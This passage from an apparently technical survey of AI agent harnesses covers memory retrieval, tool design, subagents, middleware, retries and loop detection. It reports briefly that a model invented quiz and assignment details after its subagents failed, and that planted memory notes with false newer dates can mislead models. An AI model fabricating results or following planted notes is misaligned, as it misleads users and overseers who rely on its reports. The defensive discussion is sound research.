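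Part of the loss happens when a system writes its memories. A study by He and colleagues traced sampled facts from the history into the stored memories, and in one system, Memory-R2, only 73% survived intact. Other facts survived but became harder to find because the system had split them up, reworded them or mixed them with unrelated material. Searching the raw history alongside the processed memory recovered much of the loss. With Qwen3.6-27B, it raised SimpleMem's score on LongMemEval from 73.6% to 82.8%, just above the 81.4% for plain retrieval.

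The benchmarks favour plain search. On some of them, matching rare keywords scored above 50%, which leaves less room for a more elaborate system to improve the score. The dedicated systems did answer some questions that plain retrieval missed.

Li and colleagues let an agent search unprocessed chat logs by keyword, for up to four rounds, with the neighbouring messages shown around each match. On about 2,800 questions with GPT-4o-mini, these were the average scores:

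| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Repeated keyword search by the agent | 58.2 |
| HippoRAG 2, a graph-based memory | 53.2 |
| A single keyword search | 48.8 |
| MemGPT | 28.0 |
| Zep | 26.6 |
| Mem0 | 25.1 |

Li and colleagues took the other systems' scores from an earlier paper, and GPT-4o-mini is now an old and weak model, so the order of the systems matters more than the exact gaps between their scores. *SmartSearch* (2026) goes further by removing the model from the search. It reports that agents with access to files mostly pick out names from the question, search for them and read the results, which a fixed program can also do. In its tests, the main limit on accuracy was how well the program ranked the passages it found.

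Huang and colleagues found that structure helped when memories were stored as a graph of people, things and their relations, which scored best on both LoCoMo and LongMemEval with all three models. With Qwen3-32B on LongMemEval, the graph scored 0.63 against 0.55 for a simple similarity search, but took 194 seconds per question instead of 12. It did not have the same advantage in tasks where the agent had to act. In a simulated household, loading more memories could even make the agent's decisions worse, apparently because they distracted the model from the current situation.

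Plain search over the raw record is therefore the sensible default, because it keeps the full record and is easy to maintain. A more elaborate memory should have to outperform it on the harness's intended tasks before replacing it.

### Evidence far back in a long record

In Wang and colleagues' MedMemory tasks, agents search a long patient record, kept as plain files, for details such as a dose or a diagnosis. Searching only the recent sessions answered none of the 23 questions. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accuracy ranged from 67% in ZeroClaw, another open-source harness, to 86% in Codex and Claude Code.

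Accuracy fell in every harness as the evidence lay further back. Storage does not explain this, because an old file is as readable as a new one. The agents may have started with recent sessions and stopped too early, or later entries about the same drug may have misled them. Both explanations are guesses, and with 23 questions there are only a few at each distance. Still, the pattern suggests that keeping everything is not enough if the agent has no good way to search it.

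### Stale and planted memories

Even when a harness retrieves the right note, the model may answer from an obsolete one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and a question, and told them that if statements conflicted, the higher-numbered one replaced the lower. When one statement gave the current fact and the other three were unrelated, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with an obsolete version of the fact cut accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In every error, the model gave the obsolete answer.

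The test probably exaggerates the effect of age, because the "current" facts were invented and the obsolete ones were often true. In one case, the model had to answer that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, while an older statement correctly named Beaumarchais. Some errors may reflect what the models had learned in training.

Real updates are often less explicit. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one obsolete without contradicting it. For example, a user says they cycle to work, then months later mentions having broken a leg. The questions test whether the model notices the change, rejects a request that assumes the old situation, and takes the change into account unprompted, such as when planning a commute. The best model tested got 55.2% right.

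A model is far more likely to follow a stale note if the note carries a false, newer date. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave four small Qwen3 models a stale note along with the correct value from an authoritative source. The largest, with eight billion parameters, never followed the stale note when it was presented plainly as an old note. When the note looked newer than the correct value and had other misleading features, the model followed it every time. Across all combinations of features, a false newer date raised this model's reliance on the note by 56 points, while an official-looking source raised it by only 14. The smallest model was less sensitive to the date.

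Anyone who can plant a note with a date of their choice could exploit the same weakness, though Hu and Ramachandran did not simulate an attacker. A harness can make this harder by timestamping each note itself instead of using a date written in the note.

They also tested remedies. Adding metadata to the notes improved accuracy for all four models, though more for the two larger ones. Resolving the conflict before the model saw the notes brought all four close to perfect accuracy. Outside an experiment, a system has to resolve the conflict correctly, and the *STALE* results show how hard that is when nobody states that the old fact has changed. Chao and colleagues' prototype, CUPMem, tries to do this when it saves a new memory, by searching for older memories that the new one might affect.

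### Memory that only grows

Retrieving more memory can also lead to more errors. When Poikarayil and colleagues raised the amount of text retrieved per question from 64 to 512 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32%, even though the retrieved statements always included the current fact. They recommend retiring superseded facts or marking them as inactive, while keeping a record of where they came from, but did not test this.

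Huang and colleagues found that the memory designs whose answers improved most with a longer history also slowed down the most, while simple search indexes stayed fast. A harness can therefore keep a large raw archive if it searches it with a simple index. Pruning matters more for whatever the harness loads automatically, since every outdated line in an instruction file goes into every session.

### Memories written by another model

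A model-agnostic harness may store a memory with one model and load it with another. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) tested this on coding tasks with GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model did best with its own memories, but did better with another model's memories than with none, whether the other model was stronger or weaker. On questions about images, *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) found that an eight-billion-parameter model did better with other models' memories than with its own, by about 1.3 points on two benchmarks, while larger models did about the same or slightly worse.

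However, a stronger model does not reliably write a better memory. When Gloaguen and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder instruction files written by stronger models, the average pass rate rose by 2 points on SWE-bench and fell by 3 on the new tasks.

He and colleagues had three models build memories from the same histories, then varied which model answered from them. For many systems, changing the answering model affected the score more than it did with plain retrieval. This is another reason for a model-agnostic harness to keep the raw history, so that it can rebuild the memories when the user changes the model.

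## How do tools and their coordination shape what an agent does?

A model can act only through the tools its harness offers. Two harnesses can offer the same abilities in different forms. For example, one might include a file-editing tool while the other provides only a command line. The form affects how many steps a task takes, how much it costs and how often the model's tool calls fail.

### The path of a tool call

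To make the edit to `dates.py`, a model in Fan and colleagues' harness could call a tool named `edit_file`, which the input describes in two ways. A schema lists the arguments and their types: the file's path, the old text, the new text and an optional switch for replacing every occurrence. A prose description explains when to use the tool, which errors it can return and what side effects it has. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, Claude uses the user's request and the tool's description to decide when to call a tool, so the description's wording can affect whether Claude calls it at all.

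The model then returns a structured request, which amounts to this:

```
edit_file(path="dates.py",
          old_text="return (end - start).days",
          new_text="return (end - start).days + 1")
```

The harness checks the request before it changes anything. The path must lie inside the project, the model must have read the whole file during the session, and the file must not have changed since then. The old text must occur in the file exactly once, character for character, unless the model has set the switch. The harness then follows a permission rule to allow the edit, refuse it or ask a person.

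If the request passes, the harness writes the file and returns the changed lines. For a Python file, it also runs a quick check and returns any syntax errors or undefined names, so the model can fix them before using a step to run the tests. If the request fails, the harness returns an error message, often with a suggestion, and the loop continues.

If the model changes a file with a shell command, the harness does not record the change, and `edit_file` will reject edits to that file until the model has read it again.

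Some tools run outside the harness. Anthropic distinguishes client tools, which the harness runs, from server tools such as its web search, which run on Anthropic's machines.

### One edit in two designs

The request above works by search and replace. Claude's own edit tool works the same way, while Codex uses a tool called `apply_patch`, as the programmer Simon Willison explains. A patch marks removed lines with a minus and added lines with a plus. Leaving out the lines that name the file, the same edit would look roughly like this:

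```
@@ def days_between(start, end):
-    return (end - start).days
+    return (end - start).days + 1
```

To make a search-and-replace edit, the model has to reproduce the old text exactly, so if it gets one space wrong, the harness finds no match. If the same line occurs in two functions, the harness finds two matches and cannot determine which one to change. To write a patch, the model has to follow the patch format's syntax, and a misplaced marker can make the whole patch unreadable. But one patch can change several places at once.

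A third design is meant to avoid both problems. The harness shows each line with a number and a two-character code computed from the line's content, and the model refers to the line by these, as in `2:f1`, instead of quoting it. If the file has changed in the meantime, the code no longer matches and the harness rejects the edit. *Hashline Edit Format* describes a February 2026 test in which the programmer Can Bölük compared this format with patches and with search and replace on 16 models. Bölük reported that 15 of them improved. The 180 tasks were small mechanical errors planted in existing code, such as a swapped operator, so they tested little besides editing.

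Even a strong model can misuse an unfamiliar edit tool. Willison reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 send malformed requests to Pi's edit tool, though older Claude models did not. The programmer Armin Ronacher found that Opus 4.8 wrote the correct edit and then added nonsense at the end of the request. This happened about 20% of the time when he continued one user's long session, and never with a fresh one-line request. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate. Strict tool invocation, a setting that forces the model's output to match the tool's schema, eliminated the failures in his runs.

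### A command line or a set of typed tools

An agent with a command line can already read, search and edit files, so typed tools such as `edit_file` add few abilities. They do provide checks and clearer error messages.

Hu and colleagues found that typed tools helped on ProgramBench, where the agent has to rebuild a program from its observed behaviour. When they gave the minimal mini-SWE-agent four tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files, its score rose by 4.57 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 3.54 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

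Fan and colleagues made the opposite change. In one condition, they started with their full set of tools and removed every tool that acts on the project except the shell. The table shows the success rate, with the cost per task in brackets.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, all tools | SWE-bench Verified, shell only | Terminal-Bench, all tools | Terminal-Bench, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% ($0.09) | 10.2% ($0.03) | 13.5% ($0.14) | 3.4% ($0.02) |
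| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% ($0.34) | 42.4% ($0.35) | 28.1% ($0.28) | 23.6% ($0.41) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% ($2.33) | 69.4% ($1.11) | 44.9% ($2.43) | 50.6% ($1.70) |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% ($3.14) | 45.4% ($1.72) | 37.1% ($2.22) | 43.8% ($2.75) |

The smallest model did badly with only a shell because it kept requesting tools that were no longer available. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only runs ended this way, and the average run shrank from 71 steps to 15. It had apparently learned the names of common tools in training and could not express the same operations as shell commands.

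The largest Nemotron model did slightly better with only the shell, and its cost on SWE-bench Verified fell by about half. It combined several operations into one command and made 32% fewer calls. Its largest edit in a task was typically 54 lines long instead of 18, and it returned less often to files it had already edited.

Mistral's model had the highest success rate of the four on SWE-bench Verified with all tools, but scored 23 points lower with only the shell. About a third of its shell-only runs there ended before it had edited any file, compared with 1% of its runs with all tools. On Terminal-Bench it scored higher with only the shell, although with just 89 tasks that difference could be due to chance. When it had all the tools, it used the shell for 72% of its actions on Terminal-Bench and 40% on SWE-bench Verified, so restricting it to the shell took away more of its usual actions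 on SWE-bench Verified.

A shell alone is therefore enough for some capable models, but a model's general strength does not indicate which ones. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the number of tools. Fan and colleagues' shell-only condition also removed the automatic syntax checks and used different instructions, while Hu and colleagues introduced a new mechanism for calling tools along with the four tools. The tasks also differed, and file tools may help most with writing a whole repository, which involves creating and revising many files.

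### Listing every tool or searching for one

Each tool description takes up space in every call. *Introducing Advanced Tool Use on the Claude Developer Platform*, a copy of a 2025 announcement by Anthropic, puts the descriptions for five services, including GitHub and Slack, at about 55,000 tokens. With tool search, the harness lists only a search tool and a few others, and the model looks up the rest when it needs them. *Advanced Tool Use on the Claude Developer Platform*, a set of notes on the same announcement, reports that this cut token use by 85% and raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4, now an old model.

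In MH-Lab, Wang and colleagues' experimental harness, tool search made things worse. The model had to find a tool with `tool_search` and then run it through a second tool, `tool_call`. The models found the tool they needed but then called it directly by name, as they would any listed tool, and the harness rejected the call. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, this happened in 95 of the 96 runs on clinical calculations, with an average of 18 rejected calls per run. These runs used three times as many tokens as runs with all tools listed, but scored the same.

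At least 98% of the refused calls came after a successful search, so the models failed at the calling convention rather than the search. On questions about long patient histories, hiding the tools also lowered Qwen's score from 0.88 to 0.74. GPT-OSS-120B's scores fell on all four kinds of task, with the largest drop (0.15) on the browser tasks.

The test put tool search at a disadvantage because MH-Lab has only seven file tools and fourteen browser tools. Hiding so few descriptions saves little, so almost no benefit offset the refusals.

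However, the same problem appeared in Hermes, a harness that people actually use, which also places a search layer in front of its browser tools. When Wang and colleagues turned that layer off, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B completed six of 12 browser tasks instead of two. Seeing the right tools was necessary but not enough for GPT-OSS-120B, which used the browser in all 24 of its runs instead of 3 but still completed none of the tasks.

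Wang and colleagues recommend that a tool become directly callable once the model has found it, as in Claude Code. With that change, tool search makes sense for a harness with hundreds of tools, though listing them all is simpler when there are only twenty.

### One call at a time or a program

A model can request several tools in one step. Fan and colleagues' harness, for example, runs up to eight read-only calls at once. Hu and colleagues found that on a set of software repairs, Qwen3.7-Max made 72 tool calls in 37 steps in OpenCode, but 42 calls in 44 steps in mini-SWE-agent. Requesting several tools together saves steps, but every result still enters the history.

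Programmatic tool calling, in which the model calls tools from a program it writes, keeps intermediate results out of the model's context. In an example from the notes on Anthropic's announcement, an agent is asked which teams exceeded their quarterly budget. Ordinary calls would put more than 2,000 expense items into the context, whereas a program can add them up, compare the totals with the budgets and return three names. If the task needs 20 tool calls, using a program also avoids at least 19 calls to the model. Anthropic reports that the method uses 37% fewer tokens on complex tasks.

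This method helped all four models Zeng and colleagues tested on LOCA-bench, the set of office tasks with a growing amount of information. At the 128K setting, it raised Gemini 3 Flash from 21.3% to 30.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 34.0% to 40.0%, and GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 also improved. All four used fewer tokens. With Anthropic's own version of the method, Claude reached 49.3%. Zeng and colleagues suspect that this version is closer to what Claude practised in training, but Anthropic has not published the details.

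*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) tested whether this also works for ordinary coding. It compared three sets of tools inside both Claude Code and Codex: the harness's default set, a shell with read-only browsing tools, and a single tool that runs Python and shell code and keeps its variables between calls. The agents worked on 100 SWE-bench repairs and a set of computation tasks.

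For each combination of harness and task type, pass rates differed by less than three points across the three tool sets. The sets differed mainly in cost. The table compares the single code tool with the cheaper of the other two sets.

| Kind of task | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 24.6% cheaper | 6.7% cheaper (not significant) |
| Software repair | 14.4% dearer (not significant) | 19.9% cheaper |

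In Codex, the code tool let the model combine about 2.5 operations in one step. In Claude Code, the model had to write each edit as a Python script, so the more it edited, the more output it produced. Most of the extra cost in Claude Code came from tasks that the agent failed on at least one attempt, and there was almost no extra cost on tasks that it always solved.

One weakness of the comparison is that Codex's patch tool can't be turned off, so Yang, Yu and Desell had to tell the model in the prompt not to use it. The model rarely used it. Their result fits the finding that some capable models need only a shell. In 2024, SWE-agent's special interface gave GPT-4 Turbo a seven-point lead over a plain shell, but these agents no longer showed an advantage of that size.

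A program suits work with predictable steps, such as going through every page of a catalogue. It suits exploration less well, because the model does not see the intermediate results and cannot adjust its plan when one is odd.

### Keeping a plan in view

The instructions in Fan and colleagues' harness require the model to write a plan before starting any task of about three steps or more, and to mark exactly one item as in progress. With the planning tool, the plan reappears at every step. Without it, the model could still write a plan, but the plan would end up further and further back in the history.

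For Nemotron-3 30B, the tool nearly doubled the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, from 13.6% to 25.2%. The median run grew from 5 steps to 40, and the share of runs that ended before the model had edited anything fell from 69% to 28%. The cost per task rose from $0.02 to $0.09 because the agent did more work.

For the two strongest models, planning instead shortened the runs, mostly by removing repeated checks after an edit. It cut the cost by about 30% for Nemotron-3 550B and 32% for Mistral Medium 3.5. Their success rates fell by 2.0 and 0.4 points, which is within the range of chance.

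Wang and colleagues saw the first pattern in GPT-OSS-120B. On the browser tasks, removing the plan cut the median run from 176.5 steps to 63 and lowered the score from 0.18 to about zero. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored the same on those tasks with or without a plan. On the clinical calculations, however, removing the plan raised the number of its runs without the required output from 24 to 47 of 96. Its score hardly changed because it seldom got the calculations right even with a plan.

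Hu and colleagues tested planning on ProgramBench with two models that already worked for more than 100 steps per task, and found only small gains. This fits the other results, because a visible plan mainly affects when a run ends. It raises the score of a model that stops too early and saves money with a model that checks too much.

### One agent or several

The subagents in NanoHarness work in the same folder as the main agent, have a restricted set of tools and cannot start subagents of their own.

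Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of subagents. The general subagents follow the stages of software development: requirements, architecture, coding, testing and repair. The task-specific subagents are designed for ProgramBench. One studies how the original program behaves, one runs the original and new programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs, and one reviews the result before submission. The table shows the changes relative to mini-SWE-agent.

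| Added component | Model | Score | Tool calls | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific subagents | Qwen3.7-Max | +5.91 points | +116% | +7% |
| Task-specific subagents | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +4.46 points | +73% | −10% |
| General subagents | Qwen3.7-Max | lower | +51% | +10% |
| General subagents | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | lower | +83% | +52% |

General and task-specific subagents both led to many more tool calls, but only the task-specific ones raised the ProgramBench score. That score depends on matching the original program in detail, and the task-specific subagents used their calls for this. Hu and colleagues suggest that the general subagents added coordination work and produced reports that did not fit the detailed requirements.

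The gain is not evidence that delegation helps in general, because the designers had already worked out what the benchmark rewards and written it into the subagents. The same advice might have worked as well in the main agent's instructions, though one result weakly suggests otherwise. NanoHarness's six skills, which include a procedure for comparing command-line behaviour on unusual inputs, raised the score by less than the task-specific subagents did. The skills helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro more than Qwen3.7-Max. But a skill has an effect only if the model loads it, so the comparison with subagents is imperfect.

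### Too many probes and too few

The task-specific subagents also changed how the agents explored. In ProgramBench, a probe is a run of the original program to see what it does with a given input. Hu and colleagues read failed runs of mini-SWE-agent and found two opposite patterns. Some runs used up their steps on many small probes without covering the program's main functions. Others made a few probes, wrote the program and tried it on a handful of simple inputs. With task-specific subagents, Qwen3.7-Max had fewer runs at either extreme.

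The two cases that Hu and colleagues describe compare mini-SWE-agent with the full NanoHarness:

- For jq, a program that processes structured data, mini-SWE-agent made 133 probes and its version passed 1,602 of 6,491 tests (25%). NanoHarness made 43 probes and passed 4,425 (68%).
- For calcurse, a calendar that runs in a terminal, mini-SWE-agent made 3 probes and passed 1,231 of 1,994 tests (62%). NanoHarness made 45 and passed 1,499 (75%).

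Hu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their explanation, and all the components were on, so the cases cannot show which component made the difference. They do show that the number of probes is a poor measure of how well an agent explores, since the better run had a third as many probes in one case and fifteen times as many in the other.

### When subagents make things worse

Claude Opus 4.5 completed 34.0% of LOCA-bench's tasks at the 128K setting in a plain agent loop, but 26.7% in Claude Agent, a framework from Claude's own developer. Zeng and colleagues found in the transcripts that the model often launched many subagents in parallel and used them badly. In tasks about course pages, it sent subagents to collect quizzes and assignments without giving them the tools to open the pages. They returned nothing useful, so the main agent had to start again with less room left in its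 context, and it then invented some of the quiz and assignment details.

The drop is five or six of 75 cases, and the framework differs from the plain loop in other ways, such as its compaction. Opus 4.5 also dates from November 2025, and newer models may delegate better. Delegation could still plausibly contribute to the drop, because a subagent receives only what the main agent passes on, and the main agent can leave out something essential.

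Other models rarely delegate. Wang and colleagues found that agents used a subagent in at most five runs per model. A component that the model never uses, like the skills in those runs, cannot raise the model's score, but the component's description still takes up room in every input.

### What decides whether coordination pays

Coordination helps when it meets two conditions. First, it makes the agent do necessary work that it would otherwise skip, or keeps it from repeating work. Second, the model can use the mechanism without mistakes. General subagents did not meet the first condition. MH-Lab's tool search did not meet the second, since the models found the right tools but could not call them. The subagents without tools in LOCA-bench did not meet the second condition either.

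The components also overlap. With all of them on, NanoHarness beat mini-SWE-agent by 7.37 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 6.21 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The separate gains from typed tools and task-specific subagents add up to more than that, 10.48 points for Qwen and 8.00 for DeepSeek. Part of the difference may come from compaction and the general subagents, which lowered the score on their own. Another part probably comes from components preventing the same failures, since an agent that already compares its program with the original gains less from a second reminder to do so.

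A developer therefore can't choose components by adding up their published gains. It is better to read the failed runs of the model being used and look for the cause. If runs stop before the first edit, the agent needs a plan, and if they are full of refused requests, it needs a different tool interface. If the agent never checks its work against what it is supposed to match, a subagent that does only that check is worth trying.

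## How does middleware change an agent's reliability?

Many runs fail because a command hangs, a server drops a request, a reply breaks off, or the model repeats a call that has already failed several times. These failures have little to do with the model's plan or its choice of tools. Harnesses often handle them in middleware, which a developer can add or remove without rewriting the agent loop.

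### Six places to attach code

LangChain's earlier agents gave developers too little control over the model's context, and many developers stopped using them once their projects became complicated. LangChain's *Agent Middleware* (2025) presented middleware as the remedy. The company's harness, Deep Agents, is a basic loop with a stack of middleware on top. Each piece of middleware can attach code at one or more of six points, called hooks, which LangChain's *Custom middleware* defines. *How Middleware Lets You Customize Your Agent Harness* (Runkle, 2026) gives typical uses for each hook.

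| Hook | When it runs | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| `before_agent` | Once, at the start of a run | Loading memory |
| `before_model` | Before each model call | Shortening the history |
| `wrap_model_call` | Around each model call | Retrying, or changing the available tools |
| `after_model` | After the response, before any tool runs | Asking a person for approval |
| `wrap_tool_call` | Around each tool call | Blocking a call or altering its result |
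| `after_agent` | Once, at the end of a run | Saving results and cleaning up |

In Wang and colleagues' terms, code that runs before a model call changes $C_h$, which builds the context, and code that runs around a tool call changes $U_h$, which carries out the action. Hooks can also change the stopping rule $T_h$ by ending the run early or sending it back to the model.

The two `wrap` hooks allow the most control. They receive the call as a function and can run it once, several times or not at all. A simplified retry looks like this:

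```
def wrap_tool_call(request, run_tool):
    for wait in (1, 2):
        try:
            return run_tool(request)
        except ToolFailure:
            sleep(wait)
    return run_tool(request)
```

This code tries up to three times, waiting one second after the first failure and two after the second. By default, LangChain's built-in retry does the same, but it also varies each wait slightly at random so that many agents do not all retry at once.

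### Two pieces in both orders

The order of the pieces in the stack can determine whether they work at all. The first piece in the list wraps all the others, so it receives the result of a call last. For example, a stack might contain the retry and an error catcher, which turns a tool's failure into a message the model can read. Suppose the agent fetches a web page, and the server drops the first request but would answer the second.

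With the error catcher first and the retry second, the retry is closer to the tool. It detects the failure, waits a second and tries again, and the model receives the page. If all three attempts fail, the retry passes the failure outwards to the error catcher, which turns it into a message.

When the retry middleware comes first, the error catcher is closer to the tool. The catcher turns the first failure into a message, which the retry middleware treats as a normal result, so it never retries, even though neither piece has a bug. The model gets an error after one attempt and has to use another step to call the tool again.

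Refusals cause the same problem. Model providers report a safety refusal as a successful response, so without special handling a run ends as if it had succeeded. LangChain has one middleware that turns a refusal into an error and another that switches to a different model after an error. The middleware that switches models has to come first in the list, or the error won't reach it.

LangChain avoids many such mistakes by assembling the Deep Agents middleware stack in a fixed order, with a slot for the developer's own middleware. If an interruption leaves a tool call without a result, middleware in the stack also repairs the history when the run resumes.

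Order also affects the count of model calls. A call limit that counts in `before_model` registers one call even if a retry inside `wrap_model_call` makes three, so the count can understate what a run costs.

### How small error rates add up

Long runs make small error rates expensive. Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability $e$, that errors are independent, and that one uncorrected error ruins the run. A run of $n$ steps then succeeds with probability $(1-e)^n$. With an error rate of 1% and 50 steps, this is

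$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

Now suppose that the harness or the model notices a share $d$ of the errors and retries each of those steps once, and that the retry fails with probability $r$. A step stays wrong if nobody notices the error, or if somebody does and the retry fails too:

$$e' = e\,\big[(1-d) + d\,r\big]$$

With $d = 0.9$ and $r = 0.01$, $e'$ is 0.00109, and the run succeeds with probability $0.99891^{50} \approx 0.95$. Other values give quite different results:

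| Share of errors noticed | Chance that the retry fails | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 61% |
| 50% | 1% | 78% |
| 90% | 1% | 95% |
| 99% | 1% | 99% |
| 90% | 50% | 76% |

A second retry would add less than half a point to the 95%, because nearly all the remaining failures are undetected errors. Detecting more of them would help far more than adding retries. The last row is probably more accurate for the model's own mistakes, since a model that misunderstands a task will often misunderstand it again.

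Real errors are not independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independence as a useful starting point rather than an established law, and describes a pattern in which runs tend either to go well or to derail badly. For the same average error rate, more runs succeed when errors cluster this way. If half of all runs had no errors and the other half had a 2% error rate, the average would still be 1%, but 68% of runs would succeed instead of 61%.

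Errors cluster partly because a model continues from a history that contains its own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reviewed failed runs by hand and estimated that this pattern resembled 20% of the failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in a text-based household game. These figures are rough because judging which step first went wrong is subjective. If they are about right, catching an error early also prevents some later ones, which the formula doesn't account for.

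Agents often recover from errors, so the assumption that one error ruins a run is also too harsh. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 300 work tasks and had errors labelled in a sample of the runs. Agents recovered after 89.8% of the labelled tool errors on general tasks, and 403 of the 1,400 sampled runs with full marks contained at least one error.

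### Who starts the repair

Recovery depends on both the model and the harness. *Finding the Right Fit* tried to separate their contributions by comparing ten pairs of runs on Terminal-Bench 4, two pairs for each of five models. Both runs in a pair had the same model and task, but one used OpenHands and the other Pi. The researchers labelled all 192 signs of failure that the agents could have acted on, and what the agent did after each one.

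The models began 180 of the 192 responses without a prompt from the harness. In 133 cases the response was a diagnosis or a targeted fix, which resolved the problem 116 times. In 16 cases the model changed its strategy, and this worked every time. In 11 cases, seven of them in one run, the model repeated itself. The models answered 81% of the signals with a diagnosis or targeted fix in successful runs, compared with 56% in failed runs.

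The models were thus fairly good at repairing errors once they had information about them. The two runs in a pair usually differed in whether the harness returned the failure in a form the model could use. Twenty runs are a small sample, and the researchers chose the labels, but the finding is consistent with the arithmetic, in which unnoticed errors cause most failures.

### A command that never returned

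A timeout is the simplest way to report a failure that would otherwise go unnoticed. The harness starts a clock when it runs a command, stops the command if it exceeds the limit, and returns a message saying that it timed out. Without a timeout, a command that waits forever stops the whole agent, because the loop cannot call the model again until the tool returns.

*Finding the Right Fit* describes two runs that differ in this way. The task, from a set of general terminal tasks called TUA-Bench, was to move a text box to the left side of an image. In both harnesses, the model, Kimi K3, wrote a script for the image editor GIMP but left out the final command to quit, so GIMP finished the script and waited for more input.

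In Pi, the model's first call to GIMP, made after three set-up commands, never returned. Pi's shell has no default time limit and the model had not set one, so the model received nothing more and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline without an output file.

In openJiuwen, the model's first two attempts crashed. In response to the error messages, it moved its script into a file and simplified it. The third attempt hung just as in Pi, but openJiuwen's shell has a 300-second limit and reported a timeout. The model worked out that its script never told GIMP to quit. It then found that the image was already on disk, and checked the canvas size, the background colour and the position of the text pixel by pixel. The run passed after 11 minutes.

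This involved some luck, since the hung command had written its output before it stalled. Still, the same model made the same mistake in both harnesses and corrected it only in the one where it received information about the mistake, so the Pi run isn't evidence that Kimi could not have recovered.

Across Terminal-Bench 4 and TUA-Bench, 34 Pi runs ended stuck in a command that never returned. Some models need a default time limit more than others. GPT-6 Astra had less need of one because it set its own limit on 56 to 67% of its shell calls in Pi.

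A default limit of five minutes would cut off some legitimate commands, so a sensible harness keeps the default but lets the model raise it for a particular call.

### When to retry and when to report

An automatic retry is useful for temporary failures, such as a dropped connection or an overloaded server, and saves the model a step. It doesn't help when a request is missing an argument, because the request will fail the same way each time. It can also do harm if the action has effects outside the harness. If a request to send an email times out after the server has sent it, a retry sends the email again.

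Malformed requests should go back to the model. An argument check compares the request with the tool's schema before anything runs and returns any mismatch as an error message. Fan and colleagues' harness handles every failed tool call this way. LangChain's error catcher lets the developer write the message, and the documentation advises naming the type of error rather than passing on the raw error message, which may contain sensitive details.

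A clear error message does not guarantee that an agent will recover. *Harness-Bench* reports that in 261 runs of Qwen3.8-27B in Goose, the model made 69 calls to tools that did not exist, 68 of them to `read` or `read_file`. Goose provides a shell for reading text files, which other models used. The model made no calls to nonexistent tools in OpenCode, which has a tool called `read`.

Even after a call is repaired, the model may still fail the task. In one of these tasks, a certificate recovery, the model in Goose eventually read the right file and queried the database, but it never wrote a plan, and six required files were missing at the end. In OpenCode, the same model had written its plan by the eighth request and carried out the recovery.

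### Loop detectors

A model that gets stuck tends to repeat itself, and a loop detector checks for that repetition. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) computes a short fingerprint from each call's tool name and arguments, keeps the last 20, and catches a loop within three repetitions. The developers added this detector after watching agents repeatedly try to read a file that did not exist. Their older safeguards, which counted how often the agent used the same kind of tool, triggered much later.

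Loop detection by exact matching misses a model that keeps making small variations on a bad idea. LangChain's detector instead counts edits to each file and suggests a new approach after a set number. OpenHands uses fixed rules to detect five patterns of stagnation, according to *The cognitive companion* (2026). A broader rule catches more loops but also flags more legitimate work, such as repeated edits to a file that needs them.

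After detecting a loop, the harness can warn the model or end the run. *RADAgent* (2026), a system that uses open models to analyse genetic data, detects repeated tool calls and tells the model to write its summary. It did this 14 times in six sessions, and the loop stopped in 12 of those 14 cases. In the other two, the model continued until it reached the limit on tool calls. The sample is small and covers one kind of work, in which the model had usually finished the task but did not stop.

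In *Finding the Right Fit*, OpenHands' detector ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 kept sending an edit request without the required text. Only one of these runs scored above zero. In a task about repairing a payment system, Kimi completed its design and then sent the same faulty edit four times, so the detector ended the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in Pi and openJiuwen.

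The detector did not cause the faulty requests, and a model that has made the same mistake four times may well make it again. But Kimi avoided the mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing a file. The researchers recommend, but did not test, having a harness return a structured error and a warning before it ends a run. This seems right given how often models repaired errors they could see.

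Many models do not trigger loop detectors. In the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the loop guards in Hermes never intervened.

### Step budgets

A step budget limits the number of model calls or tool calls in a run. It is a last resort that stops endless loops the other checks miss. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how, without a step budget, a single request can lead to mounting costs, a growing context and repeated actions in outside systems. They wrote a program that searches an agent's source code for loops without an effective limit, and ran it on 6,549 projects.

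The right step limit is hard to choose. LangGraph, LangChain's library for building agent loops, stops after 25 steps by default. In *Finding the Right Fit*, OpenHands allowed 500 steps, and Codex and Claude Code had no limit. A limit of 25 would have cut short most of GPT-OSS-120B's browser runs in Wang and colleagues' experimental harness.

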